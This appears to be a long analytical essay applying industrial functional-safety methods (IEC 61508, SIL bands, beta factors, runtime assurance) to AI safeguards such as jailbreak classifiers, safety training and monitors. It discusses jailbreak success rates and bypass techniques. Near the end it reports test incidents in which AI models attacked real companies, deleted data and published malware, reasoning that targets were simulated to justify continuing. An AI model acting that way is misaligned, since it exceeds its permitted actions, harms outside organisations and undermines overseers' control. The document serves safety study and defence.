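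*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this because a score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use, while a score with them combines results from two AI models. On a set of difficult tasks called Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a plain average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

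This is a fair complaint from a customer choosing between products, but it is less of a problem for a safety analyst. The EUC risk of the vessel also describes a plant that nobody operates, and analysts use it to see what the protection has to deal with.

The Firefox result does not measure EUC risk, which combines how often something happens with how bad it is. The result shows roughly how good an attacker's tool could be, but not how many people would use it, on what, or how well it would work against a defended target. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

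The same question affects how developers set thresholds for dangerous AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording separates the danger from its mitigation, much as the EUC model does. Raman and colleagues describe three common kinds of threshold, based on computing power, capability or risk. Guards don't affect the first two, since adding a classifier changes neither the computing power used to build an AI model nor what the model can do. A risk threshold can take guards into account, and the Seoul commitments allow companies to include safeguards in their definitions.

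There is a good reason to keep guards out of at least one of these thresholds. If a developer could avoid the "dangerous" category by pointing to its classifiers, nobody would have to ask whether the classifiers are good enough. Engineers would make the same mistake if they counted on the relief valve when estimating the EUC risk. A threshold that ignores guards can only establish that an AI model needs protection, so the decision to release the model must also depend on the protection. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety for uncertainty about both the risk and its mitigation.

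It is also unclear how much the tester should switch off. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of its AI models, which has no safeguards, and the Mythos version, which still refuses some requests because of its training. An analyst who counts those refusals as protection would have to estimate the EUC risk from the helpful-only version.

### What the published miss rates amount to

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-known guards of this type. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on written rules about which content to allow, and early versions focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that in its tests, 86% of jailbreaks (attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards) succeeded against the model alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were in place.

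Treating each attempt as a demand gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.044. The risk reduction factor is 1 / 0.044, or about 23, which is in the SIL 1 band. A fairer figure for the classifiers alone leaves out the 14% of attempts that the AI model stopped itself. Of the 86 attempts in 100 that would have succeeded, about 4.4 got past the classifiers. That is 5.1%, or a risk reduction factor of about 20, which is still in the SIL 1 band.

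Newer figures are harder to convert. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack several generations of classifiers and counted the serious vulnerabilities, meaning attack techniques that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older type of system and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one that reads each answer together with the question.

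Dividing 13 by 695,000 gives about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is numerically within the SIL 4 band, but this figure measures how hard the guard was to break, not how often it misses. The 695,000 queries include all the trial and error, and a technique, once found, may work most of the time it is used. Treating the figure as evidence of SIL 4 would therefore be a serious error. The two ways of measuring the same general type of guard give results three SILs apart.

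The latest published results use different measures. Gray Swan, an outside company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for 2 of 100 questions that had both harmful and legitimate uses. Showing that a miss rate is no higher than *p*₀ takes about 3 / *p*₀ tests without a failure, so 100 such tests can support a miss rate of 3% at best, which is again SIL 1.

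Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier flagged as high priority. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so it may have wrongly flagged some of the other 22%.

| Guard | Published misses | Published flags |
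|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | 4.4% of jailbreak attempts | 0.38% of production traffic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | No rate per harmful request | 0.05% of production traffic |
| Fable 5 classifiers, June 2026 | No rate per harmful request | Under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5.1 classifiers, September 2026 | 0 of 100 harmful and 2 of 100 dual-use questions | No overall rate |
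| Self-assessment on Fable 5, October 2026 | 22% of flagged conversations, 6% of high-priority ones | 1% of harmless conversations |

Most of the figures in the last column include requests that the guard was right to flag, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower. The rates for Fable 5 are much higher than those for the earlier classifiers, partly because they count whole sessions and partly because the guards cover far more subjects. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests.

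Anthropic set the Fable 5 classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Engineers do the same when they set the feed valve to close at a pressure well below the vessel's burst pressure. A wider margin catches more borderline cases and produces more "safe" failures.

None of these rates amounts to a SIL claim. A SIL for software depends on how developers specified, built and checked the software, but a classifier gets its behaviour from training data. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 would probably put such a classifier in software technology class II or III, where existing standards are not enough.

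The low-demand scale is also the wrong one, since a popular AI service may receive harmful requests all day. With 1,000 a day and a miss rate of 4.4%, 44 get through each day, or about 1.8 an hour. SIL 1 for a frequently used function allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is about 180,000 times fewer. To stay within that limit, the guard could miss only about one harmful request in four million. This comparison counts every miss as a dangerous failure, although most of the 44 answers would probably hurt nobody, and there is no obvious way to estimate what fraction would.

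### When users learn where the guard is weak

A guard's miss rate also depends on which requests people send. Suppose a guard misses half of the harmful requests of one kind and 0.1% of the rest. If 10 of 1,000 harmful requests are of that kind, it misses 5 of them and about 1 of the other 990. Its miss rate is then about 0.6%, a risk reduction factor of about 167, which falls in the band for SIL 2.

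Now suppose people learn about the weakness, and half of the 1,000 requests are of the kind the guard handles poorly. The guard misses 250 of those 500 and about 0.5 of the rest, so about 250 get through. The risk reduction factor drops to 4, which is too low for any SIL, even though nobody has changed the guard and no component has failed.

If *w* is the share of requests of the weak kind, the miss rate is 0.5*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*). The table shows the miss rate for a few values of *w*.

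| Share of the weak kind | Requests that get through, per 1,000 | Risk reduction factor | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 167 | 2 |
| 2% | 11 | 91 | 1 |
| 10% | 51 | 20 | 1 |
| 20% | 101 | 10 | None |
| 50% | 250 | 4 | None |

The guard drops below SIL 2 when the kind of request it catches less reliably makes up 1.8% of harmful requests, and below SIL 1 when that share reaches about 20%.

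The vessel has a weak spot too, since in one over-pressure out of 100 the pressure rises too fast for the valve. That share stays the same because nothing in the reactor searches for the weak spot, so engineers can measure it once and rely on the result until the process changes. More testing of the guard on today's requests would make the 0.6% estimate more precise, but the estimate would be useless a month later if users had moved to the kind the guard handles badly. Testers would learn more by measuring how the guard does on the worst kind of request anyone can find, and how long it takes to find one.

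Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's launch. It did so after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The bypass itself seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that several weaker AI models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. But the events followed the same order as in the calculation, except that the people who found the gap were researchers.

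In the invented example, a repair that cuts misses on the weak kind of request from 50% to 1% would bring the overall miss rate back to about 6 in 1,000, even if half the requests were still of that kind. Then people start looking for another gap. The guard's miss rate therefore rises and falls much as a shutdown valve's probability of failure rises between proof tests and falls after each one, but valves wear at a fairly steady rate, while knowledge of a gap can spread in a day.

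The guard's miss rate depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices a gap. Suppose that after each repair, a new kind of request that the guard handles poorly starts at zero percent of requests and grows by five percentage points a week. If the developer repairs the gap after ten weeks, the guard misses an average of about 126 requests per 1,000 over that period, compared with about 13 if the developer repairs it after one week.

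Self-assessment can reveal that a new kind of misuse is getting through, but it runs after the user has the answer, so it cannot act as a safety function for that conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Its false alarms make it better suited to guiding human reviewers than to blocking. In a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, it would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Each assessment's priority score helps reviewers decide where to start.

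Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic's published framework for rating jailbreaks accordingly lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. If these layers were independent, their risk reduction factors would multiply, as for the relief valve and the shutdown function. But a user who learns to get past one layer may learn something about the others, so multiplying published rates would be rash.

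### Open-ended uses and unmeasured harms

A hazard analysis starts from a list of what the equipment does, and for a general-purpose AI model that list is open-ended. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that failing to specify the intended application precisely is a recurring obstacle to judging whether AI can be trusted in safety-critical uses. Fable 5's classifiers cover the three subjects that Anthropic thought of. Raman and colleagues list eight categories of risk, including manipulation, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, and describe their list as incomplete. Much of that list falls outside IEC's definition of harm, which is limited to people's health, property and the environment. A competitor copying an AI model would also fall outside the definition, although Anthropic guards against this because it argues that the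 copies could spread the same abilities without the safeguards.

The shutdown function on the vessel responds to pressure, which a sensor can measure. A guard on an AI model has to estimate from words whether a request is dangerous, and the developer can revise the policy that defines "dangerous". Fable 5 blocked most searches for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 allows them when the user has the source code, as defenders usually do, and still blocks them for compiled programs. A request that counted as a demand on the guard in August therefore no longer did in September, so miss rates from before and after the change cannot be compared directly.

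As with the typed machine commands, the text alone often does not show whether a request is dangerous. A program's owner and a thief can use identical words to ask for its weaknesses. Taukoor and colleagues could solve this problem for machine commands by giving the checker the machine's state, but no sensor measures a user's intentions. The closest substitute is to find out who the user is, which is how Anthropic decides who gets Mythos 5.1. The company still knows very little about the general public.

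Harm from a text answer also depends on what a person does with it. Physics determines most of what follows when the vessel bursts, but after an AI model gives dangerous instructions, someone has to decide to use them, find the means, avoid mistakes and escape detection. Engineers have no failure database for these steps.

The chance that a harmful answer leads to a serious attack is too uncertain for the calculation to be useful. If 250 harmful answers get through every day, about 91,000 get through each year. If one in 1,000 leads to a serious attack, there are 91 attacks a year. If one in a million does, there is one attack every 11 years. Both guesses seem defensible, but the risk reduction the guard has to provide differs between them by a factor of 1,000, or three SILs.

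Even with a good estimate of the risk, the engineer would have no agreed tolerable risk to compare it with. Chauncey Starr, who helped to found risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, similar to the risks of routine living. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that nobody has agreed on such a figure for AI. They object that AI companies have filled the gap themselves, whereas Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. They are writing mainly about military AI, but a public chatbot is at least as far from having an agreed figure. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk of catastrophe from its AI models acting against its intentions as "low" (raised from "very low" in August 2026), but the formula for a SIL requires a number.

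The dispute in June also showed what happens without an agreed level. The government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, and Anthropic suspended the AI model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic has since noted that developers have no common standard for which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments have none for when to step in. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The scale would rank jailbreaks by severity but would not determine how many severe ones a year people are prepared to accept.

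## Safety training and guards that share the AI model's weaknesses

Testers can switch off the classifiers around Fable 5, but they can't switch off refusals that come from safety training, because the same weights also produce the AI model's useful and dangerous skills. This makes it unclear where safety training belongs in the EUC model. IEC 61508's rules for systems that combine safety functions with other functions determine how much an engineer may rely on these refusals.

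### One system with two jobs

The main rule is clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 2 in IEC (1999), the final draft of the first edition. If a safety-related system also performs non-safety functions, engineers have to treat all of its hardware and software as safety-related unless they show that the two kinds of function are sufficiently independent, so that a failure of a non-safety function does not cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. They also have to document how they achieved this independence and why the method works.

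Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel runs the shutdown function on the same computer as a program that prints production reports. If the report program can use up the computer's memory and stall the shutdown function, the report program needs as much care as the shutdown function. Without the relief valve, the report program would have to meet SIL 3, so most owners would buy a second computer for it.

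IEC permits combining control and protection in one system but warns that this adds complexity and can make design, validation and maintenance harder. Carrone also describes a separate protection system as the preferred arrangement. One reason is that people change control systems much more often than protective ones (61508 Association, 2023). Separate hardware also lets staff see which parts belong to the protection system and secure them. An integrated design can come close to this by restricting access to the protective part, but the owner must then take more care to keep the documents, teams and procedures separate.

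Similarly, IEC's draft of Part 1 (1997) requires engineers to designate the EUC control system as safety-related unless it is separate and independent from the protective systems. IEC repeats this condition in guidance that Omron republishes.

AI models change at least as often as control systems do, and any retraining can affect an AI model's refusals because no part of the model is set aside for them.

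### Where safety training could belong

Lundteigen describes protective measures as an addition to the ordinary control system and the inherent safety of the equipment's design. Safety training could plausibly belong to the design, the control system or the added protection, and the choice has large consequences.

If safety training is a change to the design, engineers estimate the EUC risk of the AI model with its refusals in place, and the guards have to deal only with the risk that remains. The training then needs no SIL because it is not a safety function. But a redesign calls for a new hazard analysis, since the new design may have hazards of its own. In IEC's example, the first analysis of a valve finds that it can fail open or closed, and a later look at the detailed design shows that it can also oscillate. Similarly, an AI model that has learned to refuse questions about overdoses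 might also refuse a nurse who urgently needs to know the safe limit.

The comparison with the blade is also too generous, because a blunt blade is blunt for everybody, while safety training leaves most of the dangerous skill in place and makes the AI model less likely to use it. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the AI model without classifiers. The training may greatly reduce the risk from casual users but barely reduce the risk from determined attackers.

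Safety training could instead be part of the control system, since it steers the AI model in everyday use much as a temperature controller keeps a reaction cool. Engineers can't claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary controller, but that limit would hardly matter here. With 1,000 skilled jailbreak attempts a day, about 36 an hour would get past the training, which is 3.6 million times the limit. The other conditions are harder to meet. Engineers have to determine all reasonably foreseeable ways the control system can fail dangerously, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose AI model. They also have to keep the control system separate from the protection. If a guard relies on the AI model's own judgement, as in the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues tested, the two are not separate, and the whole AI model becomes safety-related.

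A refusal seems to fit the definition of a safety function best, because the AI model detects a dangerous request, which is the demand, and gives no answer, which is the safe state. Classifying refusals this way could also let engineers claim the most risk reduction, since they could count refusals as a layer of protection with its own probability of failure. But the separation rule would then cover the whole AI model, unless the developer could show that a failure elsewhere in it cannot defeat a refusal. That looks very difficult, because some jailbreaks present a dangerous request as a translation exercise or a piece of fiction and so use one of the AI model's ordinary skills to get past the refusal. The developer would have to treat every skill, and all the text the AI model learned from, as part of a safety-related system. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 contains no method for doing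 so if the AI model is in software technology class III.

Treating safety training as a design change therefore seems the most workable choice. Engineers get no separate credit for refusals, but they need only a realistic estimate of the risk from the trained AI model. Wherever they count the refusals, they should do so only once, as with the relief valve.

### How far the effects of training carry over

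A design change should affect the equipment wherever people use it. The evidence is mixed on whether safety training affects an AI model in this way.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older versions of Claude. Training an AI model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the AI model's results on the test but not on separate audits.

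The advice experiment gave the result one would hope for from a design change. The direct training was more like adjusting a shutdown valve until it passes its proof test, without checking whether it would close in a real over-pressure. The test scores alone could not have distinguished the two.

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic and argues that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two sources are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over and Lindsey is describing what often happens. Both deal mainly with the AI model's own conduct, so they provide little evidence about whether training stops an AI model from giving competent help to an attacker.

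If safety training improves an AI model's behaviour in only some kinds of situation, the risk reduction that can be credited to it is severely limited. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations, and training reduces this to 0.1% in the kinds of situation it affects. If those make up 90% of the difficult situations people create and nothing changes in the rest, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. The training has reduced the risk by a factor of about 9, while a test confined to the improved situations would show a factor of 100. Even perfect behaviour in those situations would raise the overall factor only to 10.

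A hazard analysis has to cover more than the situations that safety training improved. A cautious analyst would therefore credit the training only in the kinds of situation that independent tests have covered, and would use results from a version of the model without safety training for everything else.

### Removing the hazard from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the AI model. This fits IEC 61508's preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it, although the standard does not cover methods for removing hazards.

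The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the AI model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the AI model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still completed about nine tenths as many tasks as before. If risk were proportional to the score, which is a crude assumption, the removal would have reduced it by a factor of 90.5 / 81, or about 1.1. A safety function must reduce risk by a factor of at least 10 to reach SIL 1. General progress since the predecessor had raised the score far more than the removal lowered it, probably because an AI model that is very good at reading and writing code can work out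 a lot about how to attack code, even if it has seen few examples.

Even so, removal has advantages that no guard has. It doesn't need to recognise a dangerous request, so it has no miss rate and causes no spurious trips. It also still works when the developer has lost control of how people run the AI model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot publicly released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the AI model, on 4 November. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to run it without whatever classifiers Moonshot uses on its own service. The developer of such an AI model can reduce the risk almost only through its design.

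The reduction is not permanent, though, because someone with the weights can train the AI model further on the missing material. It also deprives people who defend networks of some of the same help. 81% is still a high score, so an AI model like this needs guards wherever its developer can impose them.

### Two guards with one blind spot

Developers often add several guards, some of which are also language models. How much each extra guard helps depends on how often it fails at the same time as the others.

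Engineers usually calculate this with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts. The first, (1 − β)λ, covers failures that affect only that component, and the second, βλ, covers common-cause failures, which affect all the duplicates at once. If two pressure sensors each fail dangerously once in 10 years and β is 10%, a common cause will disable both about once in 100 years, however quickly staff repair single failures.

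To estimate β, engineers who follow IEC 61508 answer a checklist in Part 6 with 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, such as separation, diversity and training. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, suggest 33 more, mostly about people and programmable controllers. The combined list includes questions about whether the sensors rely on different physical principles, whether the designers of the channels worked without communicating, and whether different people maintain each channel at different times. The proposal also caps β according to the company's safety culture, at 10% where it is strong, 20% where it is moderate and 30% where it is poor.

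The same reasoning applies to guards, with the miss rate in place of the failure rate. Suppose two guards each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those requests. If a fifth of each guard's misses have a shared cause, 1% of harmful requests get past both guards. The remaining 4% that each guard misses are independent, which adds 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. The total is about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for fully independent guards.

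| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two guards miss | Risk reduction factor | Three guards miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 400 | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| 5% | 0.48% | 210 | 0.26% | 384 |
| 10% | 0.70% | 142 | 0.51% | 196 |
| 20% | 1.16% | 86 | 1.01% | 99 |
| 50% | 2.56% | 39 | 2.50% | 40 |

If the guards' misses are independent, a third guard makes the system 20 times better. If β, the share of each guard's misses that all the guards have in common, is 20%, the third guard improves the system by only about 15%. If β is 50%, it is almost useless. The Ariane 5 rocket is an extreme case, since its second guidance computer was identical to the first and added nothing.

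The one-fifth figure in this example is an assumption, and the checklist can't replace it with a better one. The method in CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-6:2025* (2025), the European copy of the draft third edition, covers common causes related to hardware, such as heat or a shared power supply. The draft adds a way to estimate β for complex chips, but two guards trained on the same text could still miss the same request, even on excellent hardware.

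### How alike language models are

Some evidence suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared an architecture or a developer, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A company that buys its second guard from a different developer may therefore gain less than it expects.

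The 60% is how often two language models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used as a value for β, which depends on how often they are wrong about the same request. Someone would have to measure that directly for guards.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, shows how such a measurement would enter the calculation. SAGE is a proposal for layered controls on AI systems that could enable catastrophic misuse. Eslamimehr calls independence an aspiration, because guards that share training data, an underlying AI model, a content policy or infrastructure tend to fail together. If engineers know nothing about the dependence, they can claim only that the guards together miss no more than the best single guard, which is 5% in the example. If a common cause affects a share γ of harmful requests, and the guards are independent for the rest with miss rates ε₁ and ε₂, the joint miss rate is at most

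γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂

With γ = 1% and miss rates of 4%, this again gives about 1.2%. Under the formula, the joint miss rate can't be guaranteed to fall below γ, however good the individual guards become. A developer who needs a joint miss rate of 0.5% and has a γ of 1% therefore can't guarantee it by improving either guard, only by reducing what the guards share.

For two guards, Eslamimehr also gives an exact formula based on the correlation ρ between their misses:

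ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂))

Testers could use it with simple data. Suppose they send 2,000 harmful requests to both guards, and each guard misses 100. If the guards were independent, both would miss about 5 of the same requests. If the testers find 24 shared misses, the joint miss rate is 1.2% and the correlation is 0.2. Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate these quantities in adversarial tests and include them in the evidence for releasing an AI model. SAGE's own experiment ran 84 test cases on each of ten AI models and compared their answers, so it gives no value for γ.

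A measured γ, like a single guard's miss rate, goes out of date once users learn about the blind spot. Adding another guard with the same blind spot would not help.

### Guards of a different kind

One way to avoid shared weaknesses is to use guards that work differently from the AI model. A permission limit, for example, can stop an AI system from opening certain files or sending money to a new recipient, and an ordinary program can check whether a requested machine speed is within the permitted range. Neither guard is trained on text, so clever wording has no effect on them.

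IEC's draft of Part 1 lists five conditions for treating protective measures as independent. The table applies them to two possible guards. The entries describe typical cases, so a particular product could do better or worse.

| Condition | Classifier built from a similar language model | Permission limit in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Totally different approach | Partly, since both judge the meaning of words | Yes, since the limit ignores the words |
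| Different type of equipment | No | Yes |
| No shared parts or services whose failure could defeat both | Often no, if both come from one underlying AI model | Yes, if the AI system cannot change the limit |
| No shared operating, maintenance or test procedures | Often no, if one team tests both with the same attacks | Depends on the developer |
| Physical separation | Possible | Possible |

If a guard does not meet all five, engineers may still treat it as independent after an analysis shows that the chance of a joint failure is low enough. For the classifier, that analysis would require the kind of measurement Eslamimehr describes.

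In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend diversity in self-driving vehicles. They warn developers not to assume that failures are independent, and advise using experimental data on correlation where possible. They also recommend monitors that watch the vehicle and its surroundings, so that safety depends less on any component that uses machine learning. However, they caution that every additional component makes the system more complex and gives attackers another target. In a later template for safety arguments, written for the UK's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide such a monitor into guards for environment, health and behaviour, and say that the claim that these guards work well together needs its own justification.

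IEC also favors simple guards because engineers often underestimate the implications of complex technology, and a simpler solution may be equally effective. It warns that a ready-made component with more functions than the job requires can be bad for safety. A general-purpose language model used as a guard has many functions it doesn't need, including the ability to follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking.

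But simple guards can detect only some hazards.

| What the AI system does | Permission limit or fixed rule | Language model as a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes files outside its own project | Stops it, because the location of the file is enough | May notice |
| Sets a machine above its permitted speed | Stops it, if someone has written the rule | May notice, if it knows the range |
| Sends a harmful message to an approved address | Lets it through | May notice |
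| Writes a program with a hidden weakness | Lets it through, although separate tests may find the weakness | May notice |
| Explains to an attacker how to break into a hospital's network | Lets it through, because answering questions is permitted | May notice |

A fixed check works when the hazard shows up in something a program can look up or measure, such as a file location, an amount or a speed. Such checks therefore suit AI systems that take actions, but they do little to stop dangerous help given as text. A list of forbidden words would catch the crudest requests, but people can rephrase them, and the list would also block legitimate requests, such as a chemistry teacher's. Guards against dangerous help therefore have to interpret language, which for now means using AI models that may share weaknesses with the model they guard.

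Simple guards can also share a common cause of failure with the AI model if nobody checks who controls them. An AI system that writes software may have access to the file that sets its own permission limits, which is the same problem as a shared engineering workstation without access protection. If an AI model wrote the guard's rules, it may have left out the same hazard that it later fails to recognise.

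A physical limit can be better than any guard. Suppose an AI system controls the feed to the pressure vessel, and the pressure rises too fast for the shutdown function only on rare occasions when the feed valve is fully open. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve from opening more than halfway would prevent these over-pressures, whether the AI system made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction. But the stop would slow production when the plant could safely run faster.

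## Arguments for keeping, redrawing or dropping the split

A mechanical stop on a feed valve limits what an AI system can do, even if nobody understands the AI. Engineers who want to keep the EUC model for AI look for protection of this kind. Other researchers would assess an AI model together with its safeguards, settle the conditions of use first, or search for hazards in how people, software and organisations interact. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 help test these positions, because in each a barrier was open and an AI model then broke into real systems.

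### Seven test runs that reached real organisations

Before releasing an AI model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises behind the incidents. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, and they did not limit where it could search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines had a live internet connection.

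| AI model | Runs | What it did | Conduct after signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and copied and deleted data | Its reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and it carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Its reasoning kept describing everything as simulated, and it carried on |
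| An unreleased AI model for internal research | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this run in less depth |

The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and neither company noticed the problem at the time. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI had reported a similar case. The fourth happened in January and was discovered in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

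In the EUC model, the AI model and its tools are the equipment, and the isolation from the internet is a protective measure. The isolation is more like the solid cover over the blade than the interlock, because it protects people without having to respond to anything. It also had to provide an unusually large share of the protection. Engineers estimate the risk of an unprotected pressure vessel on paper, and nobody runs the vessel without its shutdown function. In this test, the equipment ran without most of its protection, because Anthropic had switched off the classifiers to measure what the AI models could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

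In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs an AI model and connects it to its tools.) In September, Anthropic revised that judgement, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had meanwhile edited the evidence in the recorded runs and rerun the models from points within them. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when the signs of a real environment were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown single outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

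Anthropic now describes two faults in the AI models. One is biased reasoning, in which the models interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, in which they persist with a task even when it could do harm.

In IEC's terms, though, the hazard was the AI models' skill at breaking into systems, which the exercises were meant to measure. That hazard did not depend on either fault. The open connection exposed outsiders to it, and the two faults made harm more likely once outsiders were exposed. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. Better conduct alone would probably not have prevented all the harm, since even the AI model that stopped had already broken into a company. The open connection therefore seems to have been the more decisive cause, although this conclusion rests on Anthropic's own account.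 Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

### Trusting a simple guard instead of the AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for keeping the AI outside what people must trust. They start from an old rule that engineers should rely on a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would surround the AI with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly, and rely on those.

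*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) contrasts "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training can't make a language model dependable because the model contains huge numbers of defects that are each very rare. If a model has 100,000 defects and each one shows up once in 10 million uses, something goes wrong in 1% of uses. Finding and removing 1,000 of those defects lowers the rate only to 0.99%.

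Control engineers call the alternative runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody fully trusts operates the system, while a simple monitor checks whether the system is about to leave a safe region and, if so, switches control to a simple backup. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include the aircraft guideline F3269, the protection layers of nuclear plants and geofences, which keep drones inside a permitted area.

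The monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, the handover takes one second and the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The drone covers 20 m before it starts to brake and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, so the monitor must step in at least 70 m from the boundary. The monitor has to measure only the drone's position and speed, and the calculation is the same whether the AI misread a map or followed an attacker's instructions.

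The incidents support this view quite strongly. A network that blocks every outgoing connection would have prevented them without anyone having to know why an AI model was trying to connect. Anthropic's tests of other guards also support it. A new type of monitor, which reads an AI model's written reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, would have caught two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. It would have missed the one with Mythos 5 because it accepted the AI model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. Blocking every connection doesn't depend on judging whether the environment is real.

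AI-based guards did better when they judged actions. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But these guards were tested on cases Anthropic already knew about, so the results give little idea of what they would miss in future.

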